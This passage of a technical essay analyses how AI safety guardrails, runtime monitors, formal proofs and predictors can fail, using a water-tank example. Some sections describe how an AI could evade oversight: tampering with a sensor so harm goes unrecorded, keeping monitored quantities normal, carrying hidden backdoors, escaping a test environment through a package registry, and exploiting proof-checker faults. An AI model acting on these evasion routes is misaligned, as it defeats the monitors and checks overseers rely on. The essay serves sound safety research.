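Theory A's loss is 0.0001 × ln(0.0001 / 0.000001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999 / 0.999999), or about 0.00036 nats per observation. Theory B's loss is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.52) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.48), or about 0.00080 nats per observation. A's loss is therefore about 0.00044 nats per observation lower than B's, even though A underestimates the danger by a factor of 100.

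After 100,000 observations, A leads by 44 nats on average, or odds of about e⁴⁴ (10¹⁹) to 1. By then harm has occurred about ten times, while the expected number under A is 0.1. Each occurrence multiplies the odds in favour of B by 100, but the coin tosses favour A by more than enough to offset this. Because of chance, B would be ahead at this point in one or two runs out of a hundred.

The cautious bound doesn't help for long. If the two theories start with equal priors and α is 0.005, B leaves the plausible set once the odds against it reach about 200 to 1, which takes about 12,000 observations on average. From then on, the bound is one in a million. Even the α of 8 × 10⁻³³ that a 100-bit theory required would only delay this until about 170,000 observations. This is consistent with Proposition 4.5, which applies only if the true theory is on the list.

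The trouble comes from making each theory predict everything at once. A richer list of theories would help, since a third theory with a fair coin and the right rate of harm would soon beat the other two. Scoring the theories only on harm would also help, and B would then lead by about 36 nats after 100,000 observations. But someone would have to decide in advance which events count as harm, and data about the worst harms are scarce. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, note more generally that the theory closest to the truth overall may not suit the question someone wants to answer.

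### When more data do not help

Sometimes the posterior doesn't settle on a single theory. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions it ends up confined to a set of one or more theories, and that it need not converge.

A fair coin shows how this can happen. Suppose one theory puts the chance of heads at 0.48 and the other at 0.52. They are equally wrong, so neither gains on average, but each toss moves the logarithm of the odds between them up or down by 0.08. After 10,000 tosses, the typical distance from even odds is about 8 nats, or 3,000 to 1, and the odds may favor either theory. After a million tosses it is about 80 nats. The posterior then puts almost all the probability on one theory, and with enough further tosses it will put almost all of it on the other. If only one of the theories predicts harm,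 a guardrail that uses this posterior will alternate between long periods of blocking an action and long periods of allowing it.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the posterior got worse as the data increased. They generated each point on a graph by tossing a fair coin. For heads, they chose a random horizontal position and a height of zero plus random noise, and for tails, they put the point exactly at the origin. The best prediction of the height is therefore always zero. Their theories included the flat line at zero and more complicated curves, but every theory wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere.

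The points at the origin caused the failure, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. As the number of points grew, the posterior moved towards increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly. When the researchers gave the noise the same strength everywhere, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

The average over all the theories can still have a good logarithmic score in such a case, even though the theories that hold most of the posterior probability are each far from the truth. This is a problem for a cautious bound, because it relies on individual theories. If the number of theories is limited, the posterior can eventually recover, but in one of the settings studied this took far more data than a correct set would have needed.

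Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, raises the probability that each theory gives to the data to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 is ordinary Bayesian inference, and a power of 0 ignores the data. The method chooses the power by checking how well each candidate power would have predicted each new observation. In one example it chose about 0.4, and predictions became very good. However, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their *Supplementary material* that some problems of misspecification remain. With the two theories of coin and harm, for example, a power of 0.4 would reduce A's lead after 100,000 observations from 44 nats to about 18, but A would still win.

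### Harm that nobody records

A predictor learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in what counts as harm. Suppose a floor sensor records overflows from a tank. Harm means water on the floor under the theory "occurred", and a sensor report of water under the theory "recorded".

While the sensor works, both theories assign the same probability to every reading, so even a million accurate records leave the prior odds between them unchanged. More data of this kind cannot show that "occurred" is the theory people care about.

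Suppose the odds are even, and the AI proposes to unplug the sensor and overfill the tank. The probability of harm is 99% under "occurred" and zero under "recorded", so the average is about 50%, and any sensible guardrail blocks the action. But if the sensor then fails by itself during an overflow that was also 99% likely, the record shows no water. That result had a probability of 1% under "occurred" and 100% under "recorded", so the odds are now 100 to 1 against "occurred", and the average probability of harm for the same action falls to about 1%. Each further unrecorded harm makes the action look safer still, and after a second unrecorded overflow the average is about 0.01%.

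The guardrail therefore has to stop the first instance of tampering. A cautious bound can help, because as α approaches zero, the probability that both theories stay in the plausible set until the record fails approaches 1. If "occurred" also treats tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a failure, the theorem no longer guarantees that "occurred" stays in the set, because the guarantee covers only the theory that generates the data, which is now "recorded". The bound would then be correct about what the sensor will report.

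Developers could record each reading as "the sensor reported no water" without assuming that the floor is dry. Scientist AI's training data record people's statements in much the same way. But the 2026 design treats measurements as facts, and its safety argument does not cover tampering with the data.

### Which errors people notice

A proof no longer guarantees safety once one of its assumptions is false, however small the error. If the valve lets in 10.1 litres a minute instead of 10, the tank can reach only 951 litres, but the theorem offers no more protection than it would at 40 litres a minute. Engineers can add a margin by assuming an inflow of up to 15 litres a minute and closing the valve above 800 litres. The rise in pressure then does no harm, but the margin reduces usable capacity by 50 litres. A world model that leaves human behaviour open also errs towards caution, sometimes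 too far. If it allows a resident to leave a running hose in the tank, the verifier can't certify any controller.

A posterior usually degrades more gradually. If the inflow changes to 15 litres and no theory predicts exactly that, the posterior shifts towards the theory that comes closest, and the estimate of harm may still be useful. But the estimate can be too high or too low. A high posterior is also no evidence that a theory is good, because posteriors always add up to 1 and so only compare theories with one another. Theory A has a posterior of almost exactly 1 after ten harms that were extremely unlikely under that theory. Comparing its predictions with the number of harms would reveal the problem, but the posterior alone doesn't.

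The certificate gives even less warning that its world model is wrong, because no observation can change it. With either assurance, people notice excessive caution first. If a guardrail blocks safe actions, the town runs short of water and residents complain, whereas a risk estimate that is too low may go unnoticed until the tank overflows. The operator is therefore under pressure to loosen the guardrail but not to tighten it. If the guardrail never lets the valve open, the operator has a strong reason to raise α, which tends to remove the least probable theories first, even if one of them is true.

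## Can a wrong world model be detected before harm occurs?

Finding out whether a world model is wrong requires comparing its predictions with what happens. Statisticians have methods for checking probabilistic models this way, and control engineers have methods for checking systems with proofs. The statistical methods work much better for common events than for rare ones, which include the worst harms.

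### Posterior predictive checks

If a model is right, data simulated from it should look like the real data. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, gave a formal version of this idea, and Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended it to a wider range of measures of misfit. The basic check has four steps:

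1. Choose a test quantity, a number that can be calculated from any dataset, such as the number of overflows.
2. Draw a theory at random, with the probabilities given by the posterior.
3. Use that theory to simulate a dataset as large as the real one, and calculate the test quantity for it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the simulated quantity is at least as large as the real one.

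The resulting share is the posterior predictive p-value. If it is close to 0 or 1, the model rarely produces data like the real data.

Gelman and his co-authors tried this on a model of deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64, which assumed that the death rate rises faster and faster with age. Their test quantity measured how far the deaths were from the best-fitting curve of that kind. It was 29.3 for the real data and averaged 21.1 over 1,000 simulations, about 10% of which reached 29.3. The fit was mediocre but not clearly a failure. Plotting a few simulated datasets next to the real one was more informative, because it showed that the misfit was mostly at the older ages.

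The result depends heavily on which quantity is tested. Theory A described the coin correctly but underestimated the chance of harm by a factor of 100. After 100,000 observations and ten harms, it passes a check on the number of heads but badly fails one on the number of harms, because the chance of ten or more harms in a dataset simulated from the theory is below 1 in 10¹⁶. Testing can reveal this error only if someone thinks to count harms and some have already occurred.

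If a neural network approximates the posterior, a failed check also doesn't show whether the theories are wrong or the network approximated the posterior badly. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes these checks as one of the few diagnostics that can detect a wrong simulator, but warns that passing them is not enough to validate a model.

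### Using the data twice

The basic check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Suppose the theories allow any constant rate of harm. After ten harms in 100,000 observations, the posterior settles near 1 in 10,000, the simulated datasets contain about ten harms each, and the p-value is close to one half. It would be close to one half for almost any number of harms, so the check can hardly ever reject the model. Even if all ten harms came in the last 10,000 observations, after a change to the pipes, the total would still match the simulations.

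This is an extreme case of a general weakness in posterior predictive checks. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that their p-values tend to cluster near one half even when the model is true. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, explain that the checks therefore tend to miss misspecification. Rescaling the p-values afterwards corrects the false-alarm rate, but according to *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019), it doesn't make the checks any better at detecting a bad model.

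The better remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. In the example, a posterior fitted to the first 90,000 observations, which contained no harm, would assign a negligible probability to ten harms in the last 10,000. Splitting the data leaves less for both fitting and testing. Li and Huggins also proved that a single split can miss some errors however much data there is. For example, a check on the average will almost never fail if the model has the right average but assumes too much random variation. They propose a version that divides the data into more parts, and its chance of detecting a wrong model approaches 1 as the data grow.

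### Checking again and again

The operator of a running system will want to repeat the check as new data arrive, but each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 20 independent batches of data from a correct model, has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Someone who keeps repeating an ordinary test on a growing dataset will eventually reject a correct model. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* cites the statistician Frank Anscombe, who called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

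Sequential tests avoid the problem by measuring evidence against the model as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with £1 and bets against the model at the odds it implies. If the model is right, no strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. An operator who sounds the alarm at £20 can therefore check the data every minute for years and keep the total probability of a false alarm at or below 5%.

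How soon the alarm comes depends on how the gambler bets. If the gambler has one specific alternative to the model, the strategy that grows the winnings fastest makes them equal to the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the model. A gambler with several alternatives can split the money between them. A poor strategy doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it may take a very long time to detect anything.

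### How long it takes to notice a rare harm

Suppose a sequential test checks only for harm. The true probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 per observation, the model's estimate is 1 in a million, and the alarm sounds when the evidence against the model reaches 20 to 1. Suppose also that the gambler knows the true rate and bets on it, which makes detection as easy as possible.

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) gives a lower limit on the average number of observations any such test needs before it raises an alarm. If the total false-alarm probability is at most α, the limit is ln(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here α is 5%, so ln(1/α) is 3.0, and the divergence is the 0.00036 nats that Theory A lost on harm. The limit is therefore about 8,300 observations.

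The first accident comes after 10,000 observations on average, so the detection delay is about as long as the wait for an accident. The likelihood-ratio test is slightly slower than the limit because only accidents count against the model. Each accident multiplies the odds against the model by 100, while each observation without one lowers them by about 0.01%. After 10,000 observations without an accident, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the wrong model. The first accident triggers the alarm in about 80% of cases, and otherwise it takes at least one more. On average, the alarm comes after about 12,000 observations and 1.2 accidents.

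A more sophisticated test of the same record wouldn't help, because the optimistic model predicts a record without accidents. A warning that comes only after an accident may be acceptable when the harm is a wet floor, but it is useless when the harm must never happen even once.

Operators can do better by watching a precursor, a more frequent event that usually comes before the harm. Suppose the tank's level has to pass a warning mark before it can overflow, and 1 in 100 of these crossings ends in an overflow. The true rate of crossings is 1 in 100 observations, but the model's estimate is 1 in 10,000. The same test then raises an alarm after about 120 observations on average, and the chance of an overflow before the alarm is only about 1%.

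Watching for early signs of harm works only if the harm has a precursor and somebody has identified it. A single action that directly causes a disaster gives no such warning. The alternative is to check the assumptions behind the safety claim. If a proof assumes that an open valve lets in at most 10 litres a minute, one reliable measurement of 15 litres a minute shows that the assumption is false, even if no water has spilled.

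### Deriving a monitor from a proof

A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether the assumptions of a proof still hold. A monitor written by hand may leave out an assumption, so *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the monitor from the verified model.

ModelPlex starts with a model that already has a safety proof based on an inductive invariant. During operation, a monitor then checks whether the model allows any way to get from each measurement to the next. Doing this check from scratch each time would be too slow, so ModelPlex reduces it to ordinary arithmetic in advance and proves that the reduction is correct.

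The controller opens the valve for ten minutes if the tank holds 850 litres or less. The monitor could read the gauge every minute and check that the level has risen by at most 10 litres if the valve was open, and has not risen if it was shut. It would also check every command and reject an order to open the valve above 850 litres. As long as every check succeeds and the gauge is accurate, the proof shows that the level is still at most 950 litres, and that it will stay within that limit if the tank continues to follow the model.

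A monitor for a physical system has to react before the safety specification is violated, so checking whether the level exceeds 950 litres is not enough. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stay at least a foot from other cars. If the monitor waits until the gap is less than a foot, a crash may already be inevitable. It has to check the stopping distance instead, which depends on the speed, and the proof supplies the right formula.

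They also distinguish between bad commands and departures from the modelled physics. A monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the valve, and they prove that a suitable fallback then preserves safety. A departure from the physics is harder to handle because it shows up in the measurements only after it has happened. Their theorem for this case assumes that the fallback takes over at the start of the violation, but a real monitor detects the violation one reading later.

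For the tank, that one reading can decide whether the alarm comes in time. Suppose the inflow rises to 15 litres a minute just as the valve opens at 850 litres. A monitor that reads the gauge every ten minutes measures 1,000 litres and raises the alarm after the specification has been broken. A monitor that reads it every minute measures 865 litres, above the model's maximum of 860, and can shut the valve with 85 litres to spare.

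Even the faster monitor can be too late if something hides the violation. Suppose residents draw 5 litres a minute for the first nine minutes, so the level rises by 10 litres a minute, as the model allows, and reaches 940. If everyone then turns off the taps, the next reading is 955. The gauge could not have shown the violation earlier, but a flow meter on the inlet pipe could have. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper deals with related problems, such as inaccurate sensors and valves or motors that don't follow the controller's commands exactly. The monitor then has to infer what it can't measure from how other quantities change.

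### Something safe to switch to

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or system can act on it. Control engineers usually arrange this with the Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha and colleagues. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

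The trusted fallback controller can be much less capable than the untrusted one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the fallback can keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control once it takes over, so a single false alarm means losing the more capable controller for good. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) allows control to return to a neural network and retrains the network during operation. The fallback doesn't always need a proof of its own, because *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the fallback's proposed commands at run time. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks provably avoided collisions between groups of F-16 aircraft, although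 the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

ModelPlex monitors can trigger a fallback in the same way. But unlike the others, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), they come with a correctness proof and check the whole model, including the physics, instead of only the controller's decisions.

A monitor can therefore prevent harm only if it has three things:

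- **An observable assumption.** A flow meter can measure the inflow. Nothing can measure directly whether residents will behave tomorrow as they did last year.
- **Enough time.** The interval between readings plus the time the fallback needs must be shorter than the time from the violation to the harm.
- **A fallback that is safe when the assumption is false.** Shutting the valve works if the pressure has risen, but not if the valve is stuck. A stuck valve calls for a second valve or an overflow pipe.

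The fallback is the hardest of these to provide for a general-purpose AI. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to disable an AI system when there are signs that its world model is inaccurate, but they note that switching off a car's controller on the road isn't safe. They suggest a backup with a smaller specification and a world model that makes weaker assumptions. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe state unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period leaves the world less time to depart from the model. But no fallback can take back harmful information, such as instructions for making a toxin, after the system has released it.

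### Learned world models and changing data

Engineers wrote the tank model by hand, so its assumptions are easy to list, but a world model that a neural network has learned from data has no such list. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a learned model whose training data contained no examples of a robot entering a certain failure region. When the robot headed there, the model predicted that the robot would suddenly jump to a safe position. A safety filter that relied on these predictions therefore underestimated the danger.

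*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing the model's prediction with the next observation at every step, and making the safety filter more cautious as the gap grows. The gap is easy to measure and can be measured before any accident occurs. But a small gap shows only that the model was right about the last step, while the filter relies on predictions of future steps.

Other recent work tests whether incoming data still resemble a reference dataset. The usual method gives each new input a score, such as a classifier's confidence, and bets on how it ranks among earlier scores. If those include every score since deployment, data from after a change gradually enter the comparison and make the change look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a fixed reference set, as some earlier work did, and adjusts the bets for the set's limited size.

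Late changes can take longer to detect because a gambler who bets during a long normal period loses money and has to win it back after the change. With one earlier method, the typical delay was about nine times as long when the change came after 4,000 normal observations. Liu and colleagues divide the initial money among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so that one of them starts just after the change with its share intact. In their experiments, this detected changes that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations two to five times faster than earlier methods. They prove that if the total false-alarm probability has to stay fixed, the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even for a test that knows what the data look like before and after.

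Some changes are harmless, and an operator who gets an alarm for every change will soon ignore the alarms. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If the patients become somewhat younger, the paper's monitor adapts without an alarm, because the training data included many young people. It raises an alarm if the patients become much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children even though the patients' ages haven't changed. To detect this last change, the monitor needs data on which patients developed sepsis. When the outcome is a rare disaster, the delay of 12,000 observations therefore applies again.

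### Keeping the checked quantities normal

The discussion so far has assumed that the world model is wrong by accident. But an attacker, or an AI system with goals of its own, might deliberately keep the monitored quantities within their normal range.

| Method | What it can detect | How late it is | Can an adversary stay undetected and cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive check | Misfit in the chosen test quantity | After enough data have come in | Yes, by keeping that quantity normal |
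| Sequential test on harm | A wrong rate of recorded harm | At the first accident or later | Yes, by waiting for one large harm or preventing its recording |
| Sequential test on precursors or inputs | Changes in frequent events | Often before the first accident | Yes, by a route without the precursor |
| Prediction error of a learned model | Surprising observations | One step | Yes, if the steps before the harm are easy to predict |
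| Monitor derived from a proof | Any measured step that the proved model rules out | Before a bad command takes effect; one reading after a physical change | Only through false readings, hidden violations or harm outside the specification |

The statistical tests limit how often a correct model triggers a false alarm, but not how often a wrong model goes undetected. Dalrymple and colleagues mention backdoors that are cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. An AI with such a backdoor can produce normal data until the trigger appears, so no test of its past behaviour will reveal the danger.

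A monitor derived from a proof checks each command when the AI issues it, so the check doesn't depend on the AI's past behaviour or goals. An adversarial AI has to attack the measurements, for example by exploiting a water gauge that lags behind the actual level. Engineers can make this harder by adding a second sensor that the AI can't influence.

A Bayesian predictor's theorems cannot protect it in the same way, because no instrument can measure whether its list of theories includes the true one. An operator can only test the theories' predictions, which involves delays.

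## Who can check each kind of assurance?

A developer has an interest in declaring its own AI system safe, so regulators and customers will want to check the claim independently. A formal proof allows this to an unusual degree, because a small program can check the proof no matter who wrote it. No such program exists for a predictor's estimate of harm, so outsiders have to test the predictor.

### Finding a proof and checking it

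A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed set. A program can check the proof by confirming that every step applies a rule correctly. Finding a proof is harder than checking it. In the minute-by-minute proof for the water tank, someone had to find the right invariant, but a program can confirm almost instantly that each minute's step preserves it.

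The result of checking a formal proof doesn't depend on whether the author is honest, understands the proof or found it by luck. Nobody will ever read the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote for the 123 software libraries, but people only need to read the checker, which can be short. HOL Light, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, relies on a core of only about 400 lines, according to *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*.

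### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this difference to let a computer run code from a stranger. Their main example was the packet filter, a small program that picks out the network traffic an application wants to see. It runs fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty or malicious program could overwrite anything in memory. The kernel's designers are the "consumer" of the code and the filter's author is the "producer":

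1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It states which memory a filter may read or write, what will be true when the kernel calls the filter, and which rules a proof may use.
2. The producer writes the filter and derives a logical formula from its instructions. If the formula is true, the filter never breaks the policy. The producer then proves the formula.
3. The producer sends the machine code and the proof together.
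4. The consumer derives the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof really proves it.
5. If the check succeeds, the kernel runs the filter as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

Because of step 4, the consumer doesn't need to know whether anyone tampered with the package on the way. If someone changes the code, the formula will normally change too, so the old proof will no longer fit. If someone changes both the code and the proof so that the proof still works, the new code also obeys the policy.

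Necula and Lee wrote four filters of 8 to 47 instructions. Their theorem prover, which they call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no help. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the checker was about five pages of C. The filters also ran about ten times as fast as equivalent ones in the usual system, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs.

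Necula (1997) says in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the consumer has to trust only the checking program and its own safety policy. But the policy can contain subtle mistakes. For example, x + y − y always equals x in ordinary arithmetic, but on the processor in Necula's experiments, a register holds only numbers below 2⁶⁴, and the rule is valid only if x is one of them. If the policy had included the ordinary rule, a producer could have used it to prove something false about the machine. Necula admits that he chose the arithmetic rules rather haphazardly, adding more as he needed them.

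In the water tank example, the water company would be the consumer and the AI supplier would be the producer. The company would write the world model and the safety specification, and the supplier would send a proof with every proposed command. These proofs protect the company only if it controls the world model. A supplier who could write "an open valve adds at most 1 litre a minute" into the model could get a valid proof for a dangerous controller.

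### What the checker can't settle

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, give four conditions under which an accepted proof means that the deployed system is safe:

- **A sound checker.** It accepts only genuine proofs.
- **A consistent theory.** The axioms and rules never prove both a statement and its opposite.
- **An adequate specification.** The formal definition of safety captures what people mean by it.
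- **An adequate link to the world.** The deployed system can do nothing that the model leaves out.

Consistency is enough for the second condition because any violation of a safety property happens at a definite time. Suppose a theory proves that the level never exceeds 950 litres, but in the model it reaches 960 after an hour. Anyone can calculate that hour step by step, so the theory also proves that the level does exceed 950, which makes it inconsistent. Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A water company has little reason to worry about this, because all proofs in the theory share the assumption that it is consistent, and logicians have studied that assumption for a century.

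People have to judge the specification and the proof's link to the real world for each new system, and those best qualified to do so are often not logicians. A hydraulic engineer can say whether 10 litres a minute is a safe limit for the inflow, and the neighbours may have views on what counts as harm.

Kang and Kim illustrate the fourth condition with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents escaped their test environment through its package registry, a service for downloading software. The environment's testers had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but it could also be made to send requests to other servers. A proof based on that assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Rereading the proof would not have revealed the problem, though someone who knew the registry well might have noticed it.

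### A fault in the checker

In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If a checker accepts a proof of one contradiction, someone can therefore get it to accept a proof of any statement, including that opening the valve on a full tank is safe.

Until July 2026, Lean, one of the main programs for checking mathematical proofs, had a fault that allowed a malicious program to get a "proof" of any theorem accepted (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar, who discovered the fault, used it in a bogus proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the bogus proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because nanoda had an unrelated bug.

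*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that both human reviewers and Claude could see that Kumar's proof was a cheat. Its author bets that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

Lean's September release notes (Lean, 2026) describe three more ways to prove a contradiction, all reported by an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models. One overflows a 32-bit counter and needs at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. All three require a deliberately constructed input, so they hardly matter to mathematicians checking their own work. In guaranteed-safe AI, however, the proofs come from untrusted systems. If developers train an AI by rewarding it for accepted certificates, they also reward it for finding faults in the checker.

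The usual defence is to run several independent checkers, since a forged proof then has to exploit a fault in each. Kumar's forged proof did that, and one of the September faults also affected nanoda, so two checkers may not be enough. Another defence is to prove the checker itself correct. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* presents Candle, a version of HOL Light with such a proof, which Kumar helped to write. Once someone has fixed a fault, anyone can rerun the old certificates through the corrected checker to find those that depended on the fault.

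### What an outsider can test in a predictor

A proof is valid if it meets a mathematical definition. Kang and Kim point out that nothing comparable determines whether a probability is right, because that depends on the world. A program can check that the predictor calculated 0.5% correctly from its data and theories, but not that 0.5% is the real chance of an overflow. Outsiders can still find errors in several ways.

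An auditor can check probability estimates by measuring calibration on held-out questions, whose answers the developer did not use in training. Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 independent events, each of which the predictor gave a probability of 10%. If the predictor is calibrated, about 100 of them should happen, and the number should fall between 81 and 119 about 95% of the time. If 150 happen, the predictor is underestimating the probability of these events.

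A guardrail is even harder to check because it blocks the actions it rates as dangerous, so nobody finds out what they would have done. The auditor sees outcomes only for actions the guardrail allowed, and harm should be rare among those. A simulator could supply the missing outcomes, but then the auditor has to trust the simulator.

Scoring rules grade each forecast after the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true probability. But the score barely penalises mistakes about rare events. If the real chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 and a predictor puts it at 1 in a million, its average score is worse by only about 0.00000001. Giving a fair coin a 51% chance of heads worsens the average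 score by 10,000 times as much. The logarithmic score penalises the mistake about harm much more heavily, but an auditor still has to wait for some harm to occur.

Auditors can also check related answers for contradictions, which requires no outcomes. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of an overflow tonight at 1 in a million, the chance of a pressure surge tonight at 1%, and the chance that a surge would cause an overflow at 1 in 1,000. The last two estimates imply an overflow risk of at least 1 in 100,000, so at least one of the three must be wrong. But a predictor can be consistent and still badly wrong, like the theory that described the coin correctly and underestimated harm by a factor of 100.

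Finally, an auditor can search for actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, perhaps with the help of another AI. Like red-teaming, this search can refute a claim of safety but can't certify it.

### Three million trials

A clean record shows very little about rare harm, because after n independent trials without harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of harm per trial is still about 3/n.

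Supporting a claim that the chance of harm is 1 in a million per trial takes about three million trials without harm. At one trial a minute, that is almost six years. If harm occurs once, the claim needs about 4.7 million trials. Running 100 tanks side by side would cut the six years to three weeks, but the trials would no longer be independent if all the tanks were on the same water main.

The test is also hard to pass. A system with a true risk of exactly 1 in a million per trial has a 95% chance of causing harm at least once in three million trials. A system needs a true risk of about 1 in 28 million to have a 90% chance of causing no harm in that many trials.

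Even a test with no disasters measures only the average risk of the actions tested. Suppose one action in ten million is certain to cause a disaster. A test of three million randomly chosen actions will miss it about 74% of the time, and the auditor will then report a risk below 1 in a million. That estimate is correct for randomly chosen actions, but an AI that looks for the disastrous action can choose it every time.

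The same arithmetic applies to proofs that rely on measured failure rates. The bound on overflows from a sticking valve was based on the assumption that at most 1 in 10,000 closing commands fails. Supporting that assumption would take about 30,000 closings without a failure, but a test bench that closes a valve every ten seconds can do that in three and a half days without risking an overflow.

### Cryptographic certificates

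In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an AI agent attach a cryptographic proof to an action. Unlike a digital signature, which shows only who sent a message, the proof shows that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The recipient can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations. In some versions the recipient can do this without seeing all the data, which would help if the data included medical records.

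The method translates the policy into algebra by turning each condition into a number that is zero if the condition holds and positive if it doesn't. An equation a = b becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. For example, the policy "the valve stays shut, or the reading is at most 850 litres" becomes c² × r = 0, where c is 0 for a command to shut the valve and 1 for a command to open it, and r is 0 if the reading is at most 850 and 1 otherwise. Opening the valve at 900 litres gives 1, which violates the policy. The cryptographic proof convinces the recipient that the agent has data for which the result is zero.

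Gabbay also mentions existing systems that produce receipts showing that a given program ran correctly. In principle, such a receipt could show that a guardrail used the predictor the auditors had tested, and that the predictor returned 0.5%. This would be useful because a developer could otherwise have a good predictor audited and then deploy a cheaper one.

The receipt would be just as valid if the real risk were 10%, and a certificate for the valve would be valid even if the gauge read 850 litres while the tank held 940. Gabbay says that a certificate doesn't show that the policy was a wise choice or that the program translating it has no bugs. Someone also has to manage the cryptographic keys and parameters. The work he leaves for later includes finding out what resources are needed to produce the certificates.

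### Does incompleteness rule out certificates?

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that any fixed verifier will fail to verify some safe decisions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Hasan proves that, for any sound formal theory and any large enough number n, the theory can't prove that a specific record both complies with a policy and has a complexity above n.

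Suppose the theory could prove that some record has a complexity of more than a billion bits. A program could then search all possible proofs in order until it found one of this kind, and print the record it was about. That program needs to contain only the theory's rules and the number one billion, which take up far less than a billion bits. The statement is therefore false, because a program much shorter than a billion bits can produce the record.

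Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem is about a statement with two parts, and the part about complexity can be unprovable even when the part about compliance is easy to prove. For example, suppose a record contains a year of erratic gauge readings followed by a command, and the policy is that the valve must be shut if the latest reading is above 850 litres. The record may be extremely complex, but proving that it complies requires only the last reading and the command. More generally, if a program can decide whether any given record complies, then a theory with basic arithmetic can prove compliance for every record that does. Kang and Kim rely on the same standard fact.

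Hasan's conclusion is wrong, so the theorem doesn't rule out certificates for single decisions. If his conclusion were correct, his recommendation to attach a proof to each decision would fail too, because each proof would have to establish the compliance that he says can't always be proved.

When safety is a claim about everything a program might ever do, some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given theory, and no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Kang and Kim also show that when no program can decide a question in general, any proof search that stops after a computable number of attempts will miss infinitely many proofs that exist, however capable the AI that suggests them. A system that blocks every action without a certificate will therefore block some safe ones, which makes it less useful but no less safe, provided that doing nothing is safe. Engineers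 can reduce this problem by designing the system to be easy to prove safe.

### Harms that nobody can formalise

A proof needs a formal definition of the harm, and many harms don't have one. For example, no one can write down in logic what it means for a chatbot's reply to deepen a user's depression. A predictor can still estimate the probability of such a harm from a description in English. This is the best argument for estimators, and it is why Dalrymple and colleagues accept estimated bounds. These estimates are hard to check, but they may be the only quantitative assurance available for such harms.

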